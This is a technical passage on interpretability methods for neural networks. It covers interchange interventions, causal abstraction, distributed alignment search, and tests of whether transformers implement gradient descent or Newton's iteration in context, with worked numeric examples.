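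The hypothesis is that p plays the role of Y1, with p = 0 meaning True and any positive p meaning False. The experimenter tests this with the base (1, 1, 2, 4) and the source (1, 4, 2, 2) as follows.

1. Run the network on the source and store p, which is 3.
2. Run the network on the base up to the hidden layer, where p = 0 and q = 2. Without a swap, s would be 0.2 and the answer False.
3. Replace p with 3 and leave q at 2.
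4. Let the output layer run. Now s = 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and the network answers True.
5. Make the same swap in the left-equality algorithm. On the source, Y1 is False. The last step compares this with (2 = 4), which is also False, and returns True.

After the swap, the network and the algorithm both output True. The swap is a good test because the network outputs False on both inputs without it, so it can't have produced True by keeping the base's answer or copying the source's.

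The both-equalities algorithm makes the same prediction for this swap, and it also makes predictions about Y2, a variable the left-equality algorithm doesn't have. With the same base and source, swapping Y2 in the algorithm changes Y2 from False to True. Y1 is still True, so the output is True. In the network, the corresponding swap replaces q = 2 with q = 0. Both distances and s are then zero, and the network answers True, as predicted. The first-object algorithm has no counterpart in this hidden layer, because p is 3 for both (1, 4) and (4, 1) and so can't stand for x1.

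Swaps that should not change the answer are also informative. If the base is (1, 2, 2, 4) and the source is again (1, 4, 2, 2), the left pair is unequal in both, so the swap does not change the algorithm's answer. In the network, p rises from 1 to 3 and s falls from −1.7 to −3.5, but the answer is still True. The output layer thus treats both distances as "unequal", as the hypothesis requires.

Swapping a unit's value tests whether the network uses the information in that unit, whereas decoding tests only whether the information is present. Suppose we give the same network an extra hidden unit that copies p but has no connection to the output. A decoder could recover Y1 from this unit perfectly. But if we swap the unit's value in the first example, the answer stays False, while the algorithm predicts True. Decoding can still help an experimenter decide what to swap. Geiger and colleagues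 (2025) note that the directions a linear probe finds may be the ones that hold the variable.

### When an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network

A few swaps could succeed by luck. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when all the allowed swaps succeed. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern formulated the version used here, constructive abstraction, in 2019 for probabilistic causal models, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) adapted it to deterministic networks.

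The definition starts with an alignment map, which has two parts. The first part assigns a set of network variables to each variable of the algorithm. These sets cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. The second part gives each set a function that translates its values into values of the corresponding algorithm variable. In the example, p is assigned to Y1, and the function for Y1 sends 0 to True and positive numbers to False.

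The sets must not overlap because the algorithm's variables can be changed independently. If Y1 and Y2 shared a unit, inserting the source's value for Y1 would also overwrite part of Y2, but the same swap in the algorithm does not change Y2.

Let τ be the function that translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way, so that inserting p = 3 becomes setting Y1 to False. The algorithm H is a causal abstraction of the network L under this map if

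τ(L under i) = H under ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The equation covers the output and every intermediate variable in the algorithm. Setting the inputs also counts as an intervention, so agreement on ordinary inputs is part of the requirement.

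An allowed intervention replaces the whole set belonging to a variable, using only values that the translation function covers. Beckers and Halpern required these functions to cover every possible value, but Geiger and colleagues allow gaps. In interchange experiments, the functions cover only values that the network produces on some input, so abstraction in this sense implies nothing about what the small network would do if someone set p to 0.37.

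The experimenter chooses where in the network to look for each variable, and that choice determines the translation. Each hidden value is translated into the value the algorithm's variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same hidden value but different values of the variable, no translation exists, and the hypothesis fails for that location before any swap, as the first-object algorithm did.

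Three objects give 81 possible inputs. Swapping one variable therefore allows 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping Y1 and Y2 from separate sources allows 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues confirmed by computer that their handmade network matches the both-equalities algorithm on all of them. Most tasks have far too many inputs to check every combination, and trained networks seldom match perfectly. The usual measure is therefore interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is how often the two give the same output without intervention.

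IIA is less demanding than the definition in one respect, because it compares only the outputs and not the intermediate variables. If Y1 is True for half of the inputs, about half of the swaps leave Y1 unchanged. In an otherwise perfect network, swapping a location that has no influence still gives the right output in those cases, so the floor for IIA in such a task is about 50%. Counting equal outputs suits answers like True and False, but for real-valued predictions the natural measure is the distance between the two outputs.

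### Distributed alignment search

In the handmade network, each variable has its own units. A trained network may spread each variable over many units, so swapping individual units can fail even though the network contains the variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

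h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2 and h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2.

The network outputs True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). Suppose h1 stands for x1. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the algorithm predicts True, because the swap changes x1 from 0 to 1. In the network, the swap adds the source's h1 of 0.60 to the base's h2 of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs False and the swap fails.

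If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its coordinates become x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives the hidden values 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the alignment map.

In general, let h_b and h_s be the hidden vectors from the base and the source, R a rotation matrix, and D a diagonal matrix with ones in its first k places and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the first k rotated coordinates gives the new hidden vector

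h_b + R^T D R (h_s − h_b).

This intervention replaces the part of h_b that lies in a k-dimensional subspace and keeps the rest. Separate variables get separate blocks of coordinates, so their subspaces are orthogonal. This orthogonality takes the place of the rule that sets of units must not overlap.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation R while keeping the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. At each training step, it draws a base and one or more sources, then performs the swap in the network with the current R and the matching swap in the algorithm. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which is high when the network gives little probability to the answer the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce this loss. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number k. DAS can lower the loss only by finding directions whose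 replacement changes the output as the algorithm predicts, whereas a probe is trained directly to recover the variable's value from the hidden state.

Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to three-layer networks that had learned the hierarchical equality task perfectly, with objects represented as random vectors. For a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the best IIA over three runs of the search was as follows:

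| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The both-equalities algorithm fits layer 1 perfectly. It still scores 0.97 with only two dimensions per variable, whereas the best score from a search through groups of individual units is 0.60. In the later layers the scores fall to about chance, presumably because the network has already combined the two relations into an answer.

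The 0.90 for the left-equality algorithm is a little odd. That algorithm is the both-equalities algorithm without Y2, so a rotation that works for both variables should also work for Y1 alone. The shortfall probably comes from the search, which can get stuck, rather than from the network.

#### Learning the size of the subspace

Finding k by trial and error is feasible with 16 units but expensive with thousands. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. In the formula above, it replaces the ones and zeros in D with weights between 0 and 1. For a single variable, the weight of the j-th coordinate is roughly

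1 / (1 + exp((j − c)/β)),

where c is a learned boundary. Coordinates well below c come almost entirely from the source, those well above it almost entirely from the base, and those near it are a mixture. As the search proceeds, β shrinks and the transition gets sharper. For the final evaluation, Boundless DAS rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so the test is again a full swap.

Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 entries. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer yes or no to whether the amount lay within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. An algorithm that first checks the amount against the lower limit reached an IIA of 0.90, and one with separate checks for both limits reached 0.86. An algorithm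 that computes the midpoint of the range reached 0.70, and one that stores the range as a single variable reached 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two and 0.60 for the others. In the successful searches, each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden state's dimensions.

These scores are the best over many layers, token positions and runs of the search, so some could be too high. Tests on new prompts are therefore more convincing. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the lower-limit check on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. A rotation for the two-limit algorithm also still worked when the required answers were True and False instead of yes and no, with an IIA of 0.83.

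### What a pass licenses

Passing the test justifies claiming only that particular parts of the network play the roles of particular variables in the algorithm, on the prompts tested and under the alignment map used.

Passing does not show how the network computes these variables. The both-equalities algorithm includes the variable (x1 = x2) but doesn't specify how to compare the two objects. The small network subtracts them, but a network that looked the pair up in a table could pass the same swaps. Similarly, suppose part of an in-context learner's hidden state passes as the iterate w_1. Later layers then use that part as gradient descent uses w_1, and earlier layers give it the right value for each source prompt, but the earlier layers may not compute that value by summing residuals. To test whether they do, the experimenter would have to include the residuals as variables and swap them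 too.

Passing also doesn't show that an algorithm is the only correct description of the network. The small network passes for the both-equalities algorithm and for the left-equality algorithm. These don't conflict, because one is a less detailed description of the other. Wu and colleagues therefore describe an algorithm with 100% IIA as correct but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

A hidden representation can pass as a variable that the network has not yet computed. If a hidden layer stores x1 and x2 side by side and a later layer compares them, swapping both objects together has the same effect as swapping Y1. The pair therefore passes as the left equality, although the network has not yet computed any equality. Geiger and colleagues (2023) found a similar case in BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences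 in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace of the hidden state passed with 100% IIA as the variable "the first word implies the second". They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found a smaller part that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace was therefore storing the two words, not whether the first implied the second. In the hierarchical equality networks, the same procedure found no part that behaved like the identity of an individual object (an IIA of about 0.50), which suggests that those networks had computed the equality by layer 1.

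"These prompts" means the inputs from which the experimenter drew bases and sources. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. Testing on new prompts also protects against a search that succeeds by chance. When Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a language model with random weights, the rotations it found reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 expected from always giving the most common answer. The same rotations scored zero in the tests on new prompts.

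Changing the map can reverse the result, as in the 20-degree example. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the algorithm only under the map the experimenter tried, and a failed search is evidence against it only under maps the search could have found. DAS searches over rotations, so it can miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, and gradient descent can also miss a good rotation.

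## What would each candidate algorithm predict if one of its variables were swapped?

To predict the result of a swap, we have to write the candidate algorithm as a causal model. The table shows the four candidates in this form. Each ends by multiplying its last weight estimate by the query.

| Algorithm | Variable | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | residuals r_{k,i} = y_i − w_k·x_i | the examples, w_k |
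| | gradient g_k = Σ r_{k,i} x_i | the residuals, the inputs |
| | iterate w_{k+1} = w_k + η g_k | w_k, g_k |
| Preconditioned gradient descent | preconditioner A_k | the trained weights or the inputs |
| | iterate w_{k+1} = w_k + A_k g_k | w_k, A_k, g_k |
| Newton's iteration | S and b | the examples |
| | approximate inverse M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k | M_k, S |
| | final estimate w = M_k b | the last M_k, b |
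| Ridge regression | S and b | the examples |
| | inverse P = (S + λI)^{-1} | S |
| | estimate w = P b | P, b |

Gradient descent uses each iterate to compute the next. (We call g_k the gradient, although the gradient of the squared error is strictly −2g_k.) Because g_k also equals b − S w_k, the algorithm has a second causal model, which uses S and b at every step and omits the residuals. Both models produce the same iterates and differ only in which quantities an experimenter can swap.

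Preconditioned gradient descent adds a variable, the preconditioner A_k. If A_k is part of the trained weights, it has the same value on every prompt, and swapping it changes nothing. If the network computes it from the prompt, a swap should change the length or direction of the step. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) explains why a network might learn a fixed preconditioner. The inverse of the prompt's S/n would give the exact answer in one step, but S differs from prompt to prompt and the weights can hold only one matrix. The paper proves that, for a linear attention layer applied repeatedly with weights of a restricted form, the best fixed matrix is close to the inverse covariance of the training inputs. However, the theorem requires very long prompts, with over a million examples even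 for two passes in two dimensions.

The best fixed preconditioner can differ at ordinary prompt lengths. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) also studied two passes in two dimensions and found that the best matrix is diagonal for prompts of fewer than 15 examples. From 15 examples on, the matrix also has a skew-symmetric part, which rotates the gradient. To predict the effect of swapping a gradient in such a network, we would have to apply the network's own matrix to it, because scaling it by a step size alone would give the wrong direction.

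In Newton's iteration, by contrast, M_k depends on the inputs but not on the labels, which enter only through b. Fu and colleagues write an estimate w_k = M_k b for every round, but the next round uses M_k rather than w_k, so the intermediate estimates don't affect later rounds. This is true of Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix, but Newton's method for a general loss function recomputes its matrix at the current estimate, so each estimate affects the next. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) compares trained transformers with this second method on logistic regression.

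Ridge regression has no chain of estimates. A successful swap of the inverse P would not show whether the network used Newton's iteration or updated the inverse one example at a time. The constant λ can also be a variable. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained networks on prompts with different amounts of label noise. The best λ differs between these prompts, so the network has to estimate it from the examples. P then depends on the labels as well as the inputs, so swapping P between two prompts with the same inputs could change its value.

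### Where a transformer keeps these variables

A causal model specifies which variable to swap, but not where to find it in the network. For gradient descent, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues gives one possible, slightly inconvenient answer.

In this construction, the layer compares only inputs with inputs and passes on only labels, multiplied by −η. The label slot of token j, which starts at y_j, therefore becomes

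y_j − η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j) = y_j − (η Σ_i y_i x_i)·x_j = y_j − w_1·x_j.

The middle expression factors x_j out of the sum, and the bracketed term is the first gradient descent iterate starting from w_0 = 0. The slot now holds the regression residual r_{1,j}.

The second layer has the same weights and uses these residuals as labels. It subtracts η Σ_i r_{1,i} (x_i·x_j), which equals η g_1·x_j, or (w_2 − w_1)·x_j. This leaves y_j − w_2·x_j, the residual after two steps. Each later layer does the same. The query token starts with 0 in its label slot and is updated the same way, so after k layers the slot holds −w_k·x. A final readout flips the sign. The preconditioned version, which Gatmiry and colleagues write out layer by layer, replaces the inner product x_i·x_j with x_i·(A x_j), where A is a symmetric matrix.

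A one-dimensional case shows the bookkeeping. Let η = 0.2 and let the query be x = 1. The base prompt has the examples (1, 5) and (0, 0), and the source prompt has (1, 5) and (1, 10). (No single weight fits both source examples, as happens with noisy labels, but the algorithms run in the same way.) The label slots take these values:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, at the start | 5 | 0 | 0 |
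| Base, after layer 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Base, after layer 2 | 3.2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Source, at the start | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Source, after layer 1 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Source, after layer 2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | −4.8 |

So the network predicts 1.8 on the base and 4.8 on the source.

#### Writing in an iterate

No token in this network stores the iterate. After layer 1, the query slot holds the single number −w_1·x, which equals −w_1 here only because the problem has one dimension and the query is 1. In d dimensions, the slot would still hold one number, but w_1 would be a vector of d numbers.

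An experimenter therefore can't swap w_1 by copying it from one run to the other. They first have to compute the source's iterate, either by running gradient descent on the source prompt or, if the source inputs span all d directions, by solving y_i − r_{1,i} = w·x_i for w. They then work out what the base's slots would contain if w_1 had this value, and write those values in. For w_1 = 3, the residuals on the base examples are 5 − 3 = 2 and 0 − 0 = 0, and the query slot is −3. The second layer subtracts 0.2 × 2 from the query slot, which gives −3.4 and a prediction of 3.4.

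Copying all three slots from the source would insert 2, 7 and −3 instead. This also gives 3.4, but only because the first example is the same in both prompts and the second has input 0 in the base, so its residual of 7 has no effect. If the first base label were 4 instead of 5, the correct swap would give 3.2, but copying all three slots would still give 3.4.

Geiger and colleagues' general definition of a distributed interchange intervention covers such cases, because it permits any invertible translation of the network's state, not only a rotation. In this construction the translation depends on the prompt, because w_1 appears at each token only multiplied by that token's input. DAS learns one rotation for all prompts, so it can't express this translation.

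Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that in any linear transformer, whatever its weights, the label slot of example i has the form a y_i − w·x_i at every layer, and the query slot has the form −w·x. The number a and the vector w are the same for all tokens but depend on the layer and the prompt. Every layer therefore has an implicit weight vector w, and the label slot is an ordinary residual only if a = 1. The input slots can also gain a term y_i u, where u is another shared vector. With diagonal weight matrices, u behaves somewhat like the momentum term in an optimiser, which accumulates past gradients. The next layer's w then depends on both w and u, so swapping only w should give a different result from swapping both.

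Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's iteration has a similar property. After k rounds, token j holds x_j and the product M_k x_j, but not the matrix M_k. That is enough for the next round, because attention can compute

Σ_i M_k x_i (x_i·M_k x_j) = M_k S M_k x_j,

and subtracting this from 2M_k x_j gives M_{k+1} x_j. To swap the approximate inverse, we would have to multiply the source's matrix by each of the base's inputs and write the products into the base's tokens.

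*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a transformer that writes each estimate as a separate token, then computes the next estimate from that token and the examples. An experimenter could therefore swap in the source's estimate by copying its token into the base's sequence.

#### GD++

GD++ uses the same label slots. Von Oswald and colleagues implement it with one attention head whose value matrix also passes on the inputs, scaled by −γ. This multiplies every input, including the query, by I − γS_k, where S_k is the sum Σ x_i x_i^T over the inputs' values at that layer.

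Written in the original coordinates, this is preconditioned gradient descent. Let H_k be the product of all the factors I − γS_j applied so far. The inner product at the next layer is (H_k x_i)·(H_k x_j), and H_k is symmetric, so the step becomes

w_{k+1} = w_k + η H_k² g_k.

The preconditioner ηH_k² depends on the prompt's inputs. In the base prompt with γ = 0.1, the first layer takes its gradient step and also shrinks the inputs by a factor of 0.9, from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0. The second step is then 0.2 × 0.81 × 4 = 0.648, and the prediction is 1.648. The source has S = 2, so its factor is 0.8. Swapping this factor, which plain gradient descent does not have, into the base changes the second step to 0.2 × 0.64 × 4 = 0.512 and the prediction to 1.512.

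The transformation helps because it brings the eigenvalues of S closer together. An eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones as long as γ is not too big. Von Oswald and colleagues measured eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 prompts of 25 examples, and found γ = 0.099 in a trained network. One transformation with that γ reduces the ratio between the ends of the range from about 80 to about 16. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, GD++ converges at the same rate as Newton's iteration. The two still have different causal models, because every GD++ iterate feeds into the next one.

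### Newton's iteration and gradient descent give the same answers

Plain gradient descent and Newton's iteration are even closer. Starting from M_0 = ηI, k rounds of Newton's iteration give exactly the same estimate as 2^k gradient steps from w_0 = 0.

For the proof, let E = I − ηS. A gradient step is w_{k+1} = E w_k + ηb. Starting from zero, this gives w_1 = ηb and w_2 = η(I + E)b, and after m steps

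w_m = η(I + E + E² + ... + E^{m−1}) b.

The sum consists of the first terms of the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/(1 − r) = 1 + r + r² + ... . *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) notes that gradient descent on a quadratic loss is well known to add up this series, and derives an optimiser from it.

For Newton's iteration, let E_k = I − M_k S be the error of the approximate inverse, which each round squares. Since E_0 = E, it follows that E_k is E raised to the power 2^k, a standard result that also appears in *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (2022). The update rule is the same as M_{k+1} = (I + E_k)M_k, and applying it k times gives

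M_k = η(I + E)(I + E²)(I + E⁴) ... (I + E^{2^{k−1}}).

Multiplying out the brackets produces every power of E from 0 to 2^k − 1 exactly once, because each integer in that range has one binary expansion. So M_k = η(I + E + ... + E^{2^k − 1}), and M_k b equals w_m with m = 2^k. Each round doubles the number of terms, which is why *Convergence Rate Improvement of Richardson and Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2020) describes Newton's iteration as a fast way of expanding a power series.

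The proof never inverts S, so the identity also holds for prompts with too few examples, for noisy labels, and for step sizes so large that both methods diverge. Replacing S by S + λI throughout gives the same result for the ridge loss. By the same argument, k rounds from any M_0 match 2^k steps of gradient descent preconditioned by M_0. Fu and colleagues start from M_0 = αS, so their version of Newton's iteration matches, in the same way, gradient descent with a preconditioner computed from the prompt.

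Therefore, no test on final answers can separate the two algorithms. Rescaling the labels, moving to unfamiliar inputs, measuring implied weights and searching for adversarial prompts all compare answers, and the two algorithms give identical answers. Two networks may still behave differently if they approximate the algorithms with different errors, but that difference would only be evidence about the errors.

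The number of layers can help distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method if we assume that each layer performs at most one step. A 12-layer network then cannot perform 4,096 gradient steps. For small k, this argument is weak or even favors gradient descent. Two gradient steps take two layers in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, whereas one Newton round takes nine in Fu and colleagues', including three to set up M_0 and five to read out the prediction.

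### Five swaps in a small example

The one-dimensional prompts above are a case with k = 1. The base has S = 1 and b = 5, and the source has S = 2 and b = 15. One Newton round from M_0 = 0.2 gives M_1 = 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36 on the base and M_1 = 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32 on the source. The predictions are 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 and 0.32 × 15 = 4.8, the same as those after two gradient steps.

Swapping a variable from the source into the base breaks the tie.

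- First iterate: gradient descent continues from w_1 = 3 instead of 1, but with the base's examples. The second step adds 0.2 × (5 − 3) = 0.4, and the prediction is 3.4.
- Gradient of the second step: w_1 stays at 1. The source's gradient is 15 − 2 × 3 = 9, compared with 4 on the base, so the prediction is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8.
- Residuals after the first step: the source's residuals are 2 and 7. The base's inputs, 1 and 0, turn them into a gradient of 2 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2. With w_1 still at 1, the prediction is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.
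- Approximate inverse: Newton's iteration multiplies the source's M_1 by the base's moment vector, which gives 0.32 × 5 = 1.6.
- Moment vector: with b = 15 and the base's S, gradient descent goes to w_1 = 3 and then to 3 + 0.2 × (15 − 3) = 5.4. Newton's iteration gives 0.36 × 15 = 5.4.

The five results differ from one another and from both unaltered predictions, 1.8 and 4.8. These differences are useful even when gradient descent is the only candidate, because the first three swaps involve closely related variables. If an experimenter believes that part of the hidden state holds the gradient, but a swap there produces 1.4 instead of 2.8, that part probably holds the residuals, which the network has not yet multiplied by the inputs.

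We can distinguish ridge regression without a swap here because its predictions already differ. With λ = 1, it predicts 2.5 on the base and 5 on the source. Setting λ to 16/9 would match the 1.8 on the base, but the prediction on the source would then be about 3.97.

### Which swaps discriminate

A swap distinguishes two algorithms if they predict different outputs for it. Swapping the moment vector b doesn't, since both algorithms contain b and both predict 5.4. The predictions must match because replacing b while keeping S has the same effect as giving the network a different prompt, in this case (1, 15) and (0, 0), and the two algorithms agree on every prompt. Likewise, swapping in S = 2 and keeping b = 5 gives the answer to the prompt (1, 5) and (1, 0), which is 1.6 for both. Swapping the final estimate doesn't distinguish them either, since it gives the source's answer of 4.8 under both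 algorithms.

The first iterate, w_1, is a much better variable to swap. Newton's iteration can also produce it, since M_0 b = ηb = w_1 on every prompt, so finding it in the hidden states would not tell the algorithms apart. But Newton's iteration does not use M_0 b in later steps, so changing its value from 1 to 3 leaves the prediction at 1.8, whereas gradient descent predicts 3.4 after the same change.

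The first iterate w_1 is the moment vector b multiplied by η, so a decoder that recovers one recovers the other. If a network runs Newton's iteration and an experimenter mistakes its copy of b for w_1, the swap will produce 5.4. A network that runs gradient descent could also produce 5.4 if it keeps b for later steps and the experimenter swaps that copy along with w_1. An output of 5.4 therefore doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, although 3.4 would support gradient descent.

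Newton's iteration predicts 1.6 when the approximate inverse M_1 is swapped, but gradient descent also predicts 1.6 when S is swapped. A network that ran gradient descent and kept S somewhere in its hidden state could therefore pass a one-round test for M_1.

A second round removes this ambiguity. With two Newton rounds or four gradient steps, the unaltered base prediction is 2.952. If we insert the source's M_1 = 0.32 after the first Newton round, the error of the approximate inverse is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The second round squares it to 0.4624, so the prediction is 5 × (1 − 0.4624) = 2.688. Replacing S from the beginning gives 2.176 instead. If we set gradient descent's estimate after two steps to the value the inserted matrix implies, 0.32 × 5 = 1.6, the remaining two steps take it to 2.824. The results differ because gradient descent multiplies its remaining error by a constant factor at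 each step, here 0.8, whereas Newton's iteration squares its error.

If the source prompt differs from the base only in its labels, both have the same M_k, so swapping it changes nothing. The gradient descent iterates do differ, so such a pair is well suited to testing that algorithm. For example, the source (1, 15), (0, 0) also has w_1 = 3, and swapping this into the base again gives 3.4. To test the approximate inverse, the two prompts must have different S.

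Pairs with equal inputs can also distinguish Newton's iteration from GD++, which convergence rates can't do. In the base prompt with γ = 0.1, GD++ predicts 1.648. Swapping in w_1 = 3 changes the prediction to 3 + 0.2 × 0.81 × 2 = 3.324, while swapping an intermediate estimate in Newton's iteration still doesn't change its prediction.

The effect of a swap also depends on how early it comes. If an experimenter changes an iterate by a vector v and m gradient steps remain, the final estimate changes by (I − ηS)^m v. In the small example, one step remains, so the change of 2 becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the prediction rises from 1.8 to 3.4. With ten steps remaining, the change would shrink to about 0.21. Gradient descent therefore predicts a small effect from an early swap, because a converging algorithm corrects an altered estimate just as it corrects a bad starting point.

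## How are swaps carried out and scored when the variables are continuous vectors?

Hierarchical equality has only two possible answers, so it is easy to check whether a network and an algorithm agree after a swap. Regression outputs are continuous, so a network can come close to the algorithm's answer without matching it exactly. In the one-dimensional example above, gradient descent predicts 3.4 after a swap of the first iterate. A trained network that approximates gradient descent well might output 3.38, and IIA would count this as a failure, just like an output of 1.8 from a swap that had no effect. Regression therefore needs a score that measures the distance between the network's output and the algorithm's.

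### Counterfactual error

Geiger and colleagues (2025) give a general method for scoring an imperfect abstraction. The experimenter chooses a distance between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarize the distances. Their example compares a model that adds whole numbers with a simplified one that adds only multiples of ten. They translate between the two by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 15, the simplified model gives 10 + 10 = 20, whereas the true sum, 32, rounds down to 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45% of pairs, so the average distance is 4.5. Beckers and colleagues (2019) proposed using the maximum distance instead, which is 10 in this example.

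For regression, the natural choice is the average squared difference. Let f_N be the network's prediction after a swap and f_A the algorithm's prediction after the matching swap. The counterfactual error is

E[(f_N − f_A)²] / Var(f_A),

where the average and the variance run over random bases, sources and queries. It is 0 if the network always outputs what the algorithm predicts, and 1 if the network always outputs the mean of the algorithm's predictions. It can also exceed 1.

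DAS can minimise this quantity directly. Geiger and colleagues (2023) define its objective for any differentiable loss, not only cross-entropy. With squared error as the loss, DAS looks for the rotation that minimises the numerator. That rotation also minimises the whole expression, because the denominator depends only on the algorithm and the prompts.

A single query gives little information about the weight vector w, because the prediction w·x stays the same when w changes in a direction perpendicular to x. The experimenter can draw a new query for every pair of prompts, or repeat the same swap with many queries and fit weights to the altered network's predictions, as Akyürek and colleagues did for unaltered networks. If the query's own token holds part of the variable, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value of that part has to change with each query.

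The closest worked example comes from networks that count. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks on sequences with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token. The network then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. One algorithm for this task keeps a single count, which goes up during the demonstration and down during the response. To test for this algorithm, Grant et al. used DAS to find a subspace for the count and copied its value from a random point in one sequence (the source) to a random point in another (the base). If the base has three responses left and the source has eight, the network should then produce eight more.

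Because counts are whole numbers, Grant and colleagues could still use IIA. But a swap succeeded only if every later token was right, so a network that stopped one token late scored no better than one that stopped ten late. That difference can be informative. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, yet swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.399. The failures showed no consistent pattern, such as stopping one token early, so the two units did not simply hold a slightly inaccurate count.

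In a larger recurrent network, IIA fell smoothly as the counts got larger and as the gap between the base's and the source's counts widened, possibly because small counts appeared more often both in training the networks and in the search for the subspace. For a continuous variable, plotting the counterfactual error against the distance between the base and source values can therefore help show whether a low average error comes mostly from swaps that changed the value very little.

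### Baselines

A counterfactual error is good or bad relative to the error a useless swap would produce. Suppose that each gradient step halves the distance between the estimate and the true weights. The true weights for the base, w_b, and the source, w_s, are independent, with mean zero and equal spread. After two steps from zero, the base's estimate is 0.75 w_b. If the experimenter inserts the source's first iterate, 0.5 w_s, before the second step, the estimate should become 0.5 w_b + 0.25 w_s. The table compares this result with other possible results.

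| Result of the swap | Estimate | Counterfactual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As gradient descent predicts | 0.5 w_b + 0.25 w_s | 0 |
| No effect | 0.75 w_b | 0.4 |
| Output always zero | 0 | 1 |
| The source's answer to the base's query | 0.75 w_s | 1.6 |

So an experimenter who swaps something irrelevant gets 0.4, not 1. This baseline shrinks quickly if more steps follow the swap. If the network takes six steps and the experimenter again swaps the first iterate, a swap that changes nothing scores 0.0005. The network that Garg and colleagues trained had an ordinary prediction error of 0.0006 after 40 examples, on a similar scale, so a near-zero counterfactual error would then be no evidence. It helps to also report the squared error after the swap divided by the squared error without it. This ratio is 1 for a useless swap, however small the predicted effect.

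Another baseline is a random subspace of the same size as the one under test. A random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a fraction k/D of the squared length of any difference between two D-dimensional hidden states. For 20 dimensions out of 256, this is about 8%, so swapping it should have little effect. But Grant and colleagues usually tried subspaces with 16 dimensions and with half the dimensions of the hidden state, and kept the better one. A random subspace with half the dimensions can carry a good deal of information about any variable.

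Comparison with a random subspace is still too weak a test for a subspace found by search, because the search may exploit accidental structure in the network. Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

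Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, ran a fuller set of comparisons on recurrent networks that read a sequence of permutations of five objects and had to report their combined effect. Partway through training, these networks could tell apart only 20 classes of results, each defined by the locations of two of the objects. Zhang and Li averaged the hidden states within each class and found the few directions that best separated the averages. There were three such directions in each of four networks and seven in each of the other two. They then replaced the base's values along these directions with the source's and let the network read the rest of the base's sequence. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0–99.9% of predictions followed the source's class, within 2.5 percentage points of the result of swapping the whole layer. When they swapped only the remaining directions,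 89.1–99.9% of predictions still followed the base's class, showing that the rest of the layer had little influence on the class.

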